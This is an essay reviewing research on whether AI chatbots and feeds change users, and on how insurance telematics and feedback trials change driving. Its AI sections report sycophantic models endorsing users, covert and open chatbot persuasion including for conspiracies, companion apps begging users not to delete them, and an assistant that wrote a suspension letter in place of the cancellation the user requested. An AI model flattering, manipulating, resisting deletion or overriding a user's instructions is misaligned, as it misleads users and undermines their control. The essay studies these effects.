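In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, according to a copy on the company's forum.

The episode is good evidence that training on real users' approval can push a widely used product towards flattery. But OpenAI's account includes no measurements of whether the users changed. The flattery may have won their approval without changing them, because people who already like being agreed with will give agreement a thumbs-up.

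### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. They first found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51 per cent of cases.

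Two experiments followed. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and then read either a flattering or a more critical AI response to it. They answered questions as if they were the person in the story. In the other, 800 people were randomly assigned to a flattering or a more critical AI and spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with it.

| Difference between the flattering and critical versions, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
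|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still substantial for a single conversation. Participants also rated the flattering version's answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason for the effect on relationships is that the flattering version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

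Random assignment rules out self-selection. But every participant either talked to an AI or read its responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers also recorded only people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they ever apologised.

The results also do not establish that a system gains from changing people's judgement. Flattery raises ratings and makes people surer that they are right, but ratings could rise just as much if nobody changed their mind about the conflict. In that case, training on ratings would still produce the harm, but as a side effect. The change in judgement would be a means to an end if people came back more often because they had grown surer of themselves.

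### Switching a feed on and off

For recommenders, the best evidence of this kind comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from accounts they didn't. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed it.

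Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged with X and moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of policy priorities and current political issues (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

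The other 3,759 people had already been using the algorithm, and switching it off had no detectable effect on their political views. The estimated change in the same index was 0.02 standard deviations. This group was three times as large as the first, so an effect would have been easier to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. They used a browser extension to record what some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 15 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed (33 and 32 per cent). The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11 per cent, against 27) and more from political activists (27 per cent, against 22). People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. Those accounts then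 appeared in their chronological feeds too, so switching the algorithm off would not have restored what they saw before.

This may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The study tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it.

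Self-selection cannot explain the shift to the right, because people were assigned to switch feeds at random. But it might explain part of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. People had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological one were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control.

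The results also bear on Russell's claim that algorithms push people towards the extremes to make their clicks more predictable. People's opinions changed, but their party loyalties and hostility towards the other side did not, though seven weeks may be too short for those to change. The algorithm favoured popular posts: those in its feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. But it could have changed people's opinions simply because popular posts on X in 2023 leaned further to the right. To support Russell's explanation, researchers would have to show that users became easier to engage because their opinions had changed, and that the algorithm had learnt to exploit this.

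### Open and hidden persuasion

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue with each person individually. When researchers tell it to do so in experiments, the immediate effects are large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points straight after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders.

AI can also persuade people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against it, and on average people's beliefs moved substantially in the direction it argued. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted the AI more and found it more informative. A later correction reversed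 the effect, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded people to give money to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

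These experiments put people into conversations that they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

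| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

By the earlier measure, the covert argument would move someone from the middle of the group to the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

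That seems right for political opinions, which few people discuss with a chatbot every day. But a small average effect could come from a weak argument or from one that rarely came up. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, a shift of 10 points among those users would produce an average shift of 1 point. The result may also not carry over to subjects that people raise constantly, such as their relationships, their work or the chatbot itself. Researchers wrote the instructions in all three studies, so none of them tested whether a system would try to persuade users on its own.

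### Goodbyes and cancellations

Companies that make companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct reason to influence people, because longer conversations count as more engagement. De Freitas and colleagues, cited in Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), found that emotional appeals can keep a conversation going after the user says goodbye. This change in behaviour directly increases the engagement a company may be seeking, but it is not necessarily a change in preferences. Someone who stays for ten more minutes out of guilt may like the app less afterwards. A designer could also script such appeals, so they do not require a system that learns.

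Yang collected 118 public reports of AI systems drawing on past conversations or resisting what users wanted. Some described companions that begged users not to delete them, and role-playing systems that wrote that the user's character stayed after the user had decided to leave. Such reports can show that these behaviors happen but not how often, because people are more likely to post about a strange experience than an ordinary one.

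In an experiment with 360 people, Yang tested what happens when an assistant quietly replaces what someone asked for. Participants told the AI to write a cancellation letter. In one condition, it instead wrote a letter asking for a suspension, based on what it had inferred from earlier conversation, and 75 per cent sent it. Only 11 of the people who sent it gave cancellation as their final intention. The others may have come to agree with the AI, or may have adjusted their answer to match the letter. When the AI openly resisted the request, fewer people sent a letter, but those who did sent the one they had asked for.

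People don't always notice this kind of influence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies across 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair was neutral and the other was designed to be manipulative. The participants readily spotted claims of false authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that thumbs-down ratings will miss some of the influence that a company would want to catch.

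### Changing people and learning to change them

The X study comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The feed was a real product that favoured engaging posts, people's opinions changed, and random assignment rules out self-selection as the cause. But the study doesn't show that changing opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective, or that the algorithm had learnt to change them. For GPT-4o, we know more about what the company rewarded but almost nothing about how the model affected its users.

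Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. They say the conversations in one case look consistent with the behaviour in their simulations and could have resulted from training for engagement. But there are too few cases to tell whether training was the cause. Companion apps may also attract people who are already isolated or in distress, and a chatbot can give terrible advice without having learnt that such advice earns good feedback.

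Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the available evidence. He argues that if AI were as persuasive in everyday life as it is in experiments, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it, and the results should be visible. This is a reasonable argument against dramatic effects, but a weaker one against small, gradual effects. Without a comparison group, nobody would notice if a chatbot had shifted its users' opinions by one point in eight weeks.

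Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help because the app happened to offer both feeds. A similar experiment on the effects of training on approval would need two versions of the same chatbot, one trained on thumbs-ups and one not, and real users to assign to each version and follow for months. Outsiders can't run it because only the company has both the versions and the users.

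## Does monitored insurance make drivers safer, or attract safer drivers?

Car insurers have records of a kind that outsiders lack for chatbots: who joined a monitoring programme, who refused, and how many claims each group made afterwards. One large American insurer shared these records with two economists, who were free to publish whatever they found. Their paper, *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), separates the effect of monitoring on how people drive from differences in who signs up.

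The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when the insurer introduced monitoring. Jin and Vasserman included only policies with one driver and one car, so that the policyholder was also the person driving. They counted liability claims, which arise when a policyholder is at least partly to blame for a crash involving someone else. These are harder to hide than damage to the policyholder's own car, because the other driver wants compensation. The average customer made 0.05 of these claims every six months, or one every ten years.

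### From invitation to renewal

The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers, and only once. They had to decide before they saw the prices for different levels of cover. The insurer told them which habits counted against them (high mileage, night driving, speeding and hard braking) and the average and range of the later discounts, but not how it calculated a discount from those habits. Everyone who accepted got a discount on the first six months, averaging 4.6 per cent, regardless of how they drove.

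A small device arrived by post within a week, and the driver plugged it into the car. It had to record about 100 to 150 days of driving by the end of the fifth month. Drivers could look up their trips online, and the insurer offered reminders by text message, app notifications, and a beep from the device when it recorded an event such as a hard stop.

For the first two months, drivers could see their projected discount and quit without penalty. Anyone who quit later got the largest possible surcharge at renewal. Of those who started, 27 per cent quit, nearly all in the first two months.

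The insurer then reduced the recordings to a single score, higher for worse driving, and used it to set the renewal price. Drivers who finished got an extra 7 per cent off on average, though some paid more than before. Monitoring stopped, but the discount or surcharge carried over into later renewals. Between 10 and 20 per cent of customers completed the programme, depending on the state and the year.

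Other programmes of the time had similar rules. *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions*, by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, describes one that monitored drivers for up to 26 weeks, let them leave at any time and offered a permanent discount of up to 25 per cent. About 30 per cent of the new customers in the study's data signed up.

An insurer can profit from monitoring in two ways. Safer driving means fewer claims, and the insurer can use the score to identify customers who cost less than their age and record suggest, while competitors don't know who they are. An earlier version of Jin and Vasserman's paper (2019) gives the example of a driver whom every insurer would charge $100. If monitoring reveals that she is 30 per cent safer than expected, her own insurer can offer her much less than $30 off and still be confident of keeping her.

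### Claims during and after monitoring

The insurer had no claim histories of its own for people who had just joined, so Jin and Vasserman could not compare drivers' claims before and during monitoring. Instead, they compared claims during monitoring with claims afterwards. If the device made people drive more carefully, their claims should rise once monitoring ended.

Claims might also rise or fall over time for every customer, so they subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same months. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Before any adjustment for the drivers' characteristics, the estimates imply these figures:

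| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First period | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who finished monitoring | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The monitored drivers' claims rose by 7 while the others' fell by 1, a difference of 8. The full calculation uses this equation:

Cᵢₜ = α + τmᵢ + ωPostₜ + θ(mᵢ × Postₜ) + xᵢₜ′β + εᵢₜ

Cᵢₜ is the number of claims that driver i makes in period t. mᵢ is 1 for drivers who finished monitoring and 0 for the rest, and Postₜ is 0 in the first period and 1 afterwards. τ is the gap between the two groups during monitoring, and ω is the change over time among unmonitored drivers. xᵢₜ covers everything else the insurer used to set prices, such as age, car, location and driving record, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The answer is θ, the extra rise in claims among monitored drivers once monitoring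 ends. In the table, α is 45, τ is −13, ω is −1 and θ is 8.

With the adjustments, θ is 0.009, or 9 claims per 1,000 drivers, with a standard error of about 1. The monitored drivers made 23 per cent fewer claims during the monitoring period than afterwards. This calculation uses only the roughly 756,000 customers who stayed for at least 18 months.

In their summary, Jin and Vasserman report a reduction of 30 per cent, which is what they would expect if monitoring had lasted the whole six-month period. The device recorded for an average of 142 of the roughly 182 days, and dividing 23 per cent by 142/182 gives 29.5 per cent. This assumes that people were more careful only on days when the device was recording. A second calculation used differences in how long monitoring lasted, which arose mostly from faulty devices and late deliveries, and produced almost the same answer.

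Jin and Vasserman checked whether the two groups' claims were converging anyway, for reasons unrelated to the device. They used a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They repeated the calculation for later pairs of periods, pretending that monitoring had ended six, twelve or eighteen months after it really had. The results were −1, 0 and −1 claims per 1,000 drivers, none distinguishable from zero, so the change came when monitoring stopped.

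### Who signed up, and what changed

In the first period, monitored drivers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. The behaviour effect accounts for 9 of the 14 (64 per cent). The other 5 are due to the selection effect, since the monitored drivers would have made fewer claims even without a device.

When nobody had a device any more, the drivers who had completed monitoring still made about 5 fewer claims per 1,000 than the others, which matches the earlier figure. Jin and Vasserman conclude that these drivers had been safer all along, in ways the insurer had not detected from its usual information about age, car and record.

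In the six months after monitoring, the fifth of monitored drivers with the best scores made 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores made 40 per cent more.

Suppose unmonitored drivers make 45 claims per 1,000. Similar drivers with the device make 31, and an insurer that credits the whole gap to the device will announce a fall of 31 per cent. But without it the same people would have made 40 claims, so the true fall is 9 out of 40, or about 23 per cent. (It is a coincidence that the wrong answer is so close to the 30 per cent that Jin and Vasserman calculate for a full six months.)

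The mistake gets worse if a government uses the figure to predict what would happen if every driver had a device. Based on the simple comparison, it would expect 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers. But 5 of those 14 are due only to careful drivers being in one group and not the other, a difference that disappears once everyone is in the same group.

Both effects are worth money to the insurer, but only the behaviour effect prevents crashes. To value each effect, Jin and Vasserman modelled the market with and without monitoring. With monitoring, customers gained the equivalent of $11.60 per driver per year, the insurer gained $7.90 and its competitors lost $6.20, for a net gain of $13.30. When they removed the behaviour effect from the model, the net gain fell to $4.80, and the industry as a whole made less profit than without monitoring.

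### The same comparison in a randomised study

Researchers often try to deal with self-selection by adjusting for the differences they can measure. A study of workplace wellness programmes tested how well this works. American employers offer staff health checks, classes and cash rewards through these programmes, hoping to reduce medical bills and sick leave. Most of the evidence for the programmes came from workers or firms that had chosen to take part.

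In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) set up such a programme at the University of Illinois. They invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 did. They offered the programme to 3,300 of these, chosen at random, and kept the other 1,534 as a control group. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and activities such as tai chi and weight management. Employees could attend in paid time and earn between $50 and $650 over two years. In the first year, 56 per cent of those offered the programme completed the screening and the questionnaire.

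These participants already had lower medical spending than the colleagues who had turned the offer down, and they were more likely to have run in a local race and to use the campus gyms. But they were also less likely to have had no medical spending at all, so they were not simply the healthiest people.

Jones and colleagues could then analyse the same programme in two ways. They could take the usual approach of comparing participants with non-participants and adjusting for their backgrounds. They could also compare everyone offered the programme with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took part, and then work out what effect on participants would account for the difference.

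| Participants' medical spending | Difference per month |
|---|---|
| Before the programme, compared with non-participants | −$115 |
| First year, compared with non-participants, after adjustment | −$104 |
| First year, estimated from the random assignment | +$52 |

In the usual comparison, the programme appears to have saved over $100 a month for each participant, but roughly the same gap existed before it began. The estimate from random assignment has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −$64 to +$169, so it shows no clear effect in either direction. Even a 99 per cent interval excludes the apparent saving. Jones and colleagues had adjusted for far more than most studies can, choosing from survey answers, earlier spending and combinations of the two, but the adjusted comparison still showed a saving that random assignment did not support.

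The other results were similar to those for spending. In the first year, the programme had no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including sick leave, gym visits and how healthy people said they were. In the other two, more employees reported ever having had a health screening, which was part of the programme, and more believed that management cared about health and safety, though this second effect disappeared after the first year. The study's confidence intervals also ruled out 84 per cent of 112 earlier estimates of the effects on medical spending and absence. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, the programme changed what employees believed about their health but had no effect on clinical measurements.

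An employer might still profit from such a programme. The participants' medical bills were so much lower that the university would have covered the programme's whole cost if the share of such people on its staff had risen by 4.3 percentage points. Jones and colleagues found no sign that the programme made people more likely to stay, and their study could not test whether it would attract new recruits.

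The Illinois results cast doubt on any insurer's comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers that adjusts for age and postcode. They cast less doubt on the findings of Jin and Vasserman, who also compared drivers with themselves over time. A rough version of their method would have removed most of the apparent savings in Illinois. Without adjustment, participants spent $138 a month less than non-participants during the first year, but they had already been spending $115 less beforehand, so the gap grew by only $23.

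The wellness programme's failure also gives little reason to expect a driving programme to fail. The university paid people for attending and completing activities, whether or not their health improved, whereas the insurer's renewal discount depended on how people drove.

### What could be wrong with the driving estimate

Comparing drivers with themselves can still mislead if people sign up at an unusual moment in their lives. Suppose people between jobs drive very little, so they are keener on a device that rewards low mileage. Six months later, many of them have found work and are commuting again. Their claims rise at about the time the monitoring ends, so the rise looks like evidence that the device had been making them careful. The placebo tests wouldn't detect this, because these drivers' mileage has settled by the later periods. Several years of claims from before the drivers signed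 up would help, but Jin and Vasserman did not have them.

The estimate could also err in the opposite direction. Because it comes from claims rising after monitoring, it can detect only changes that wear off. If drivers learnt to keep a longer distance from the car in front and continued to do so, the calculation would count the improvement as selection, and the true behaviour effect would be more than 64 per cent of the gap. Jin and Vasserman looked for signs of learning using drivers' earlier speeding violations and could not reject the possibility that there was none. This doesn't show that nobody learnt anything, but it gives no reason to think the split is badly wrong.

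Everyone in the monitored group was a volunteer, and some may have accepted because they knew they could easily drive more carefully for a few months. Jin and Vasserman think the effect is probably larger for these drivers than for the average driver. They found no systematic differences in the effect by age, sex or other recorded characteristics, but this comparison covered only people who had signed up.

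Jin and Vasserman also counted drivers who quit monitoring as unmonitored. If people quit because they found they couldn't improve, those who remained would be unusually good at improving. Crashes do not seem to have made people quit, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers came within a week of someone quitting. When Jin and Vasserman included everyone who had started monitoring, the estimated effect of a full six months was larger.

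The programme also recorded drivers, beeped at them and promised them money at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the change came from being watched and how much from being paid. They can separate these effects only by varying them independently, as in randomised trials such as *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*, by Ebert, McDonald and colleagues.

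Jin and Vasserman have since changed the paper's subtitle and rewritten its summary, but the 30 per cent figure is the same. Jin's September 2022 CV lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*. In January 2026, the research index EconPapers still listed it only as a working paper.

### Why refusing did not become a warning sign

If careful drivers are more likely to accept monitoring, an insurer can infer that those who refuse are less careful on average. In theory, this can push almost everyone into the programme, a process economists call *unravelling*.

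Suppose five drivers cost $300, $350, $400, $450 and $500 a year to insure. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, $400. It then offers monitoring, which reveals what each driver costs and lets them pay that instead. The two cheapest drivers accept. The other three cost $450 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $450, and the $400 driver accepts as well. The price for the last two then rises to $475, so the $450 driver accepts too. Only the $500 driver still refuses, and the insurer can infer that driver's cost from the refusal.

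Now suppose that each driver dislikes monitoring as much as losing $93. The $300 driver still accepts because monitoring saves $100. The price for the other four then rises to $425. The $350 driver would save only $75 by joining, and so refuses. The process stops with one of the five drivers in the programme.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver's dislike of monitoring was equivalent to $93. They inferred this from drivers' choices, by working out how much drivers stood to gain and how strong a dislike would explain the number who refused. The estimate therefore includes concern about privacy, the nuisance of the device, the effort of driving carefully and any misunderstandings about the programme. The typical discounts for opting in and renewing were smaller, adding up to about $73 over the first year on the average six-month premium of $632.

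The $93 estimate of drivers' dislike of monitoring assumes that they look only one year ahead, although the renewal discount can last much longer. If drivers count those later savings, their dislike must be greater than $93 to explain why so few accepted monitoring. The estimated dislike was lower among safer drivers, which strengthened the selection effect.

Privacy concerns appear to be part of why some drivers decline or leave monitoring programmes. While Soleymanian and colleagues were collecting their data, the insurer they studied tightened its limits on the use of location data. They estimate that this raised adoption by about 10 per cent. Later, after a widely reported data breach at Target, a retailer unconnected to the insurer, drivers already in the programme became more likely to drop out.

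Competition also limited unravelling. In the example, drivers who refuse monitoring have to pay whatever the insurer asks, but real drivers could buy ordinary cover elsewhere. In the three states in Jin and Vasserman's market model, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. Jin and Vasserman point out in the earlier version that, because car insurance is compulsory, an insurer without competitors could have forced everyone into the programme by making refusal expensive enough.

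This insurer added no surcharge for refusing monitoring, partly because some state regulators dislike price increases. Even without that pressure, the most profitable policy in the model was to charge unmonitored drivers only 2.7 per cent more and raise the opt-in discount from 4.6 to 22.1 per cent. That would have increased the monitored share of the whole market only from 3.0 to 4.4 per cent. Competition imposed these limits even though drivers were slow to switch insurers. The average customer passed up $284 a year by not taking a better offer from another company.

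Monitoring has since become more common, though estimates of its market share vary. *Mitigating moral hazard with usage-based insurance* (2024) puts the share in single digits and treats this as a puzzle, because standard theory predicts that insurers and customers will adopt any monitoring that provides useful information. Rough Notes' *Why is usage-based auto insurance getting more attention than usage-based health insurance* cites a 2024 article by the research company J.D. Power, which reports that about 17 per cent of drivers have monitored policies, more than double the share a decade earlier. Some insurers, such as Root, sell only monitored policies.

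Jin and Vasserman did not try to predict what would happen if most drivers accepted monitoring. The drivers who still refused would probably be riskier than those who refused in 2016, and fewer companies might compete to insure them without a device. Their premiums could then rise even if no insurer meant to punish refusal, making it harder to regard signing up as a free choice.

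## What makes drivers change, and does the change last?

When a driver in a monitoring programme starts braking more gently, the cause could be the money, the feedback, a goal to aim for, or knowing they are being watched. The cause matters most when monitoring ends. A driver who brakes gently only to earn a discount has no reason to continue once the insurer has set the price, but one who has learnt from the device's warning beeps to leave a bigger gap still knows how to do it. Jin and Vasserman's finding that claims rose after monitoring suggests that much of the change was temporary.

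### Six months of recordings

Crashes are too rare to show how someone's driving changes from week to week, but a device's recordings can. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) analysed daily recordings from a US insurer whose programme attracted about 40,000 new customers in 15 states between 2012 and 2014.

The average number of hard brakes fell from 5.5 a day in the first week to fewer than 3 in the twenty-sixth. Part of the drop was a selection effect, because just over a third of customers left early, and many who left after seeing their updated discount were worse drivers. Soleymanian and colleagues therefore compared each driver's braking over time. They put the reduction at 21 per cent, a figure they kept in the version published in 2019, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*. Daily mileage did not fall. Driving less can be harder than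 braking gently, since it may mean finding another way to get to work.

The average driver's score had risen by 4.6 points by week 26, and more than half of that gain, 2.6 points, came in the second week. Hard braking levelled off after about six weeks and the score after about 11, and neither got worse while the device was in the car. The fast start suggests that many drivers already knew how to drive more gently and only needed a reason to.

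To find out whether saving money was part of why drivers improved, Soleymanian and colleagues compared states with different insurance laws. Four of the 15 states had a no-fault system, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Premiums there averaged $131 a month, compared with $102 in the other states. The discount was a percentage of the premium, so the same improvement in driving saved more money in the no-fault states. Drivers there raised their scores by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 4.6 in the other states. This fits the idea that money matters, but the two groups of states can differ in many other ways, such as traffic and weather.

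Age is even harder to interpret. Drivers aged 35 or under gained 8.6 points, while those over 65 gained less than one. Young drivers may have gained more because they pay higher premiums and so have more to save, or because they have less experience and more to learn.

Nobody assigned these customers to the programme at random, and the insurer had no recordings of customers who stayed out of it, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Someone who has just bought a car, for example, may brake more smoothly after a few weeks as they get used to it. The first week is also a poor baseline, because the device was already recording. If being watched makes people careful from the first day, a comparison with the first week misses that effect.

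### A trial in which everyone was watched

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania dealt with both problems in a randomised trial. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full and was written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Ebert and colleagues later published the trial in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention*.

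They recruited drivers through Facebook and Instagram adverts that offered $150 for taking part. The drivers installed a phone app that used the same algorithms as many insurers' apps but gave no feedback on driving. After six weeks of recording, the researchers randomly assigned 1,449 people to four groups for the next 12 weeks:

| Group | Drivers | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (control) | 372 | Recording only |
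| Standard feedback | 369 | Weekly scores and tips on four behaviours, and up to $100 at the end for safe driving |
| Assigned goal | 356 | The same offer of $100, with tips and a weekly target for their lowest-scoring behaviour |
| Chosen goal | 352 | The same offer of $100, with tips and a weekly target for a behaviour they picked themselves |

The four behaviours were speeding (by at least 10 miles per hour), hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. An assigned target was usually five points above the driver's current score. Drivers who met it got a harder one, and those who missed it three weeks running moved on to another behaviour. Drivers with goals also had an on-screen car, modelled on the games in insurers' apps, that gained features such as massage seats when they met a target. The feedback and the chance to earn money stopped after the 12 weeks, but the app kept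 recording everyone's driving for another six weeks.

The trial used a control group to cancel out the effect of being watched. If drivers slow down because an app is recording them, they do so in all four groups, and the same goes for changes in the weather or the novelty of the app. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the feedback, goals and money. The trial cannot measure the effect of being watched, because it has no unwatched drivers to compare with.

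| Behaviour | Control, 12-week programme | Other groups, 12-week programme | Control, 6 weeks after | Other groups, 6 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score (out of 100) | 76.2 | 78.8–79.4 | 76.2 | 78.9–79.4 |
| Speeding (minutes per hour) | 2.3 | 2.0–2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7–8.2 | 9.2 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6–9.7 | 11.8 | 8.5–10.4 |
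| Handheld phone use (minutes per hour) | 3.6 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

During the programme, the three groups that received feedback sped 11 to 13 per cent less than the control group, braked hard 16 to 21 per cent less often and accelerated rapidly 16 to 25 per cent less often. Their phone use did not change.

Drivers' own impressions were an unreliable measure of these effects. About half the control group agreed that the programme had helped them be safer drivers, although they had received no feedback and their average score was 76.2 both before and during the 12 weeks.

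The goals made little difference. Both groups with goals scored 79.4 overall and the standard group scored 78.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial didn't fully separate the approaches. All three groups could look up their scores for all four behaviours, and in the first week the standard group tried to improve an average of 1.7 behaviours, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 in the groups with goals. Drivers in the standard group, who got general feedback, had apparently chosen for themselves what to work on.

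The trial also cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of money, since every group that got one got the other. In the exit survey, 67 per cent of these drivers called the chance to earn money very or extremely helpful, compared with 54 per cent for the weekly feedback. Yet their improvements earned them an average of only $2.67 more each than the control group's driving would have earned. The prospect of $100 may have motivated them more than the amount they actually stood to gain by improving, or the money may mainly have given them a reason to pay attention to the scores.

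### Why phone use did not change

Before the programme, the average driver handled a phone for 6.3 per cent of driving time and sped for 4.0 per cent. The app's scoring formula turned these into scores of 93 out of 100 for phone use and 71 for speeding. A driver comparing the two scores would have worked on speeding. The programme gave assigned-goal drivers their lowest-scoring behaviour to work on, so only 4 per cent of them started with phone use. In Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), Ebert says that the average driver had in effect received an "A" for phone use and should have got a "C".

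The trial did not test this explanation, and there are others. Phone use may be a harder habit to break because checking a message is rewarding in a way that braking hard is not. But two other trials show that phone use falls when a programme concentrates on it.

In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) studied 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive who already used its monitoring app. Their premiums did not depend on phone use. For seven weeks in 2019, some got weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers, some could earn money for keeping it low, and some got both. In two of the groups, the researchers used tactics from behavioural economics. They paid the money weekly, told drivers to expect it, warned that they would withhold it if phone use was too high, and showed each driver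 a running total of what they had lost.

| Programme | Change in handheld phone use during it (seconds per hour, compared with control) | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 | +14 |
| Up to $50 at the end, no feedback | −18 | −1 |
| Up to $50 at the end, with feedback | −38 | −11 |
| Up to $7.15 a week, with feedback | −56 | −10 |
| Up to $14.29 a week, with feedback | −42 | −12 |

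Only the three programmes that combined money with feedback had a statistically significant effect, cutting phone use by 15 to 21 per cent. Delgado and colleagues go too far in concluding that neither feedback alone nor money at the end alone changed behaviour. The estimates for those two programmes, 22 and 18 seconds, add up to close to the 38 seconds for the combination, so each may have had a modest effect that was too small to detect with about 330 drivers per group. The amount of money seems to matter less than one might expect, as doubling the weekly payment brought no further improvement.

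In *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested a ten-week programme on 1,653 Progressive customers who handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. One group got a phone mount, tips for hands-free use, a commitment exercise, and a game with weekly goals and competition against other drivers. They cut their handheld use by 20.5 per cent compared with a control group that got only safety education. Another group got all this plus money and cut theirs by 27.6 per cent. Goals and competition can therefore work without payment, at least when combined with the other measures.

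Drivers in these trials improved what the programme drew attention to and little else. People who put down their phones in Delgado's trial didn't brake or accelerate any more gently, and those who braked more gently in the Pennsylvania trial went on using their phones. If monitoring had made drivers more careful in general, their other behaviours should have improved somewhat too. What a programme scores, and how strictly, therefore strongly influences what drivers change.

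### When feedback helps and when it backfires

In an earlier trial, reported in *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour*, Stevenson, Harris and colleagues (2021) followed 174 drivers over 28 weeks. One group got weekly summaries by text message, and another got the same summaries but also lost money for risky driving. Neither group significantly reduced speeding, hard braking or hard acceleration, but the group that could lose money scored 2.6 points higher than the control group on a 100-point measure combining these behaviours. With so few drivers, the trial could easily have missed real changes in single behaviours.

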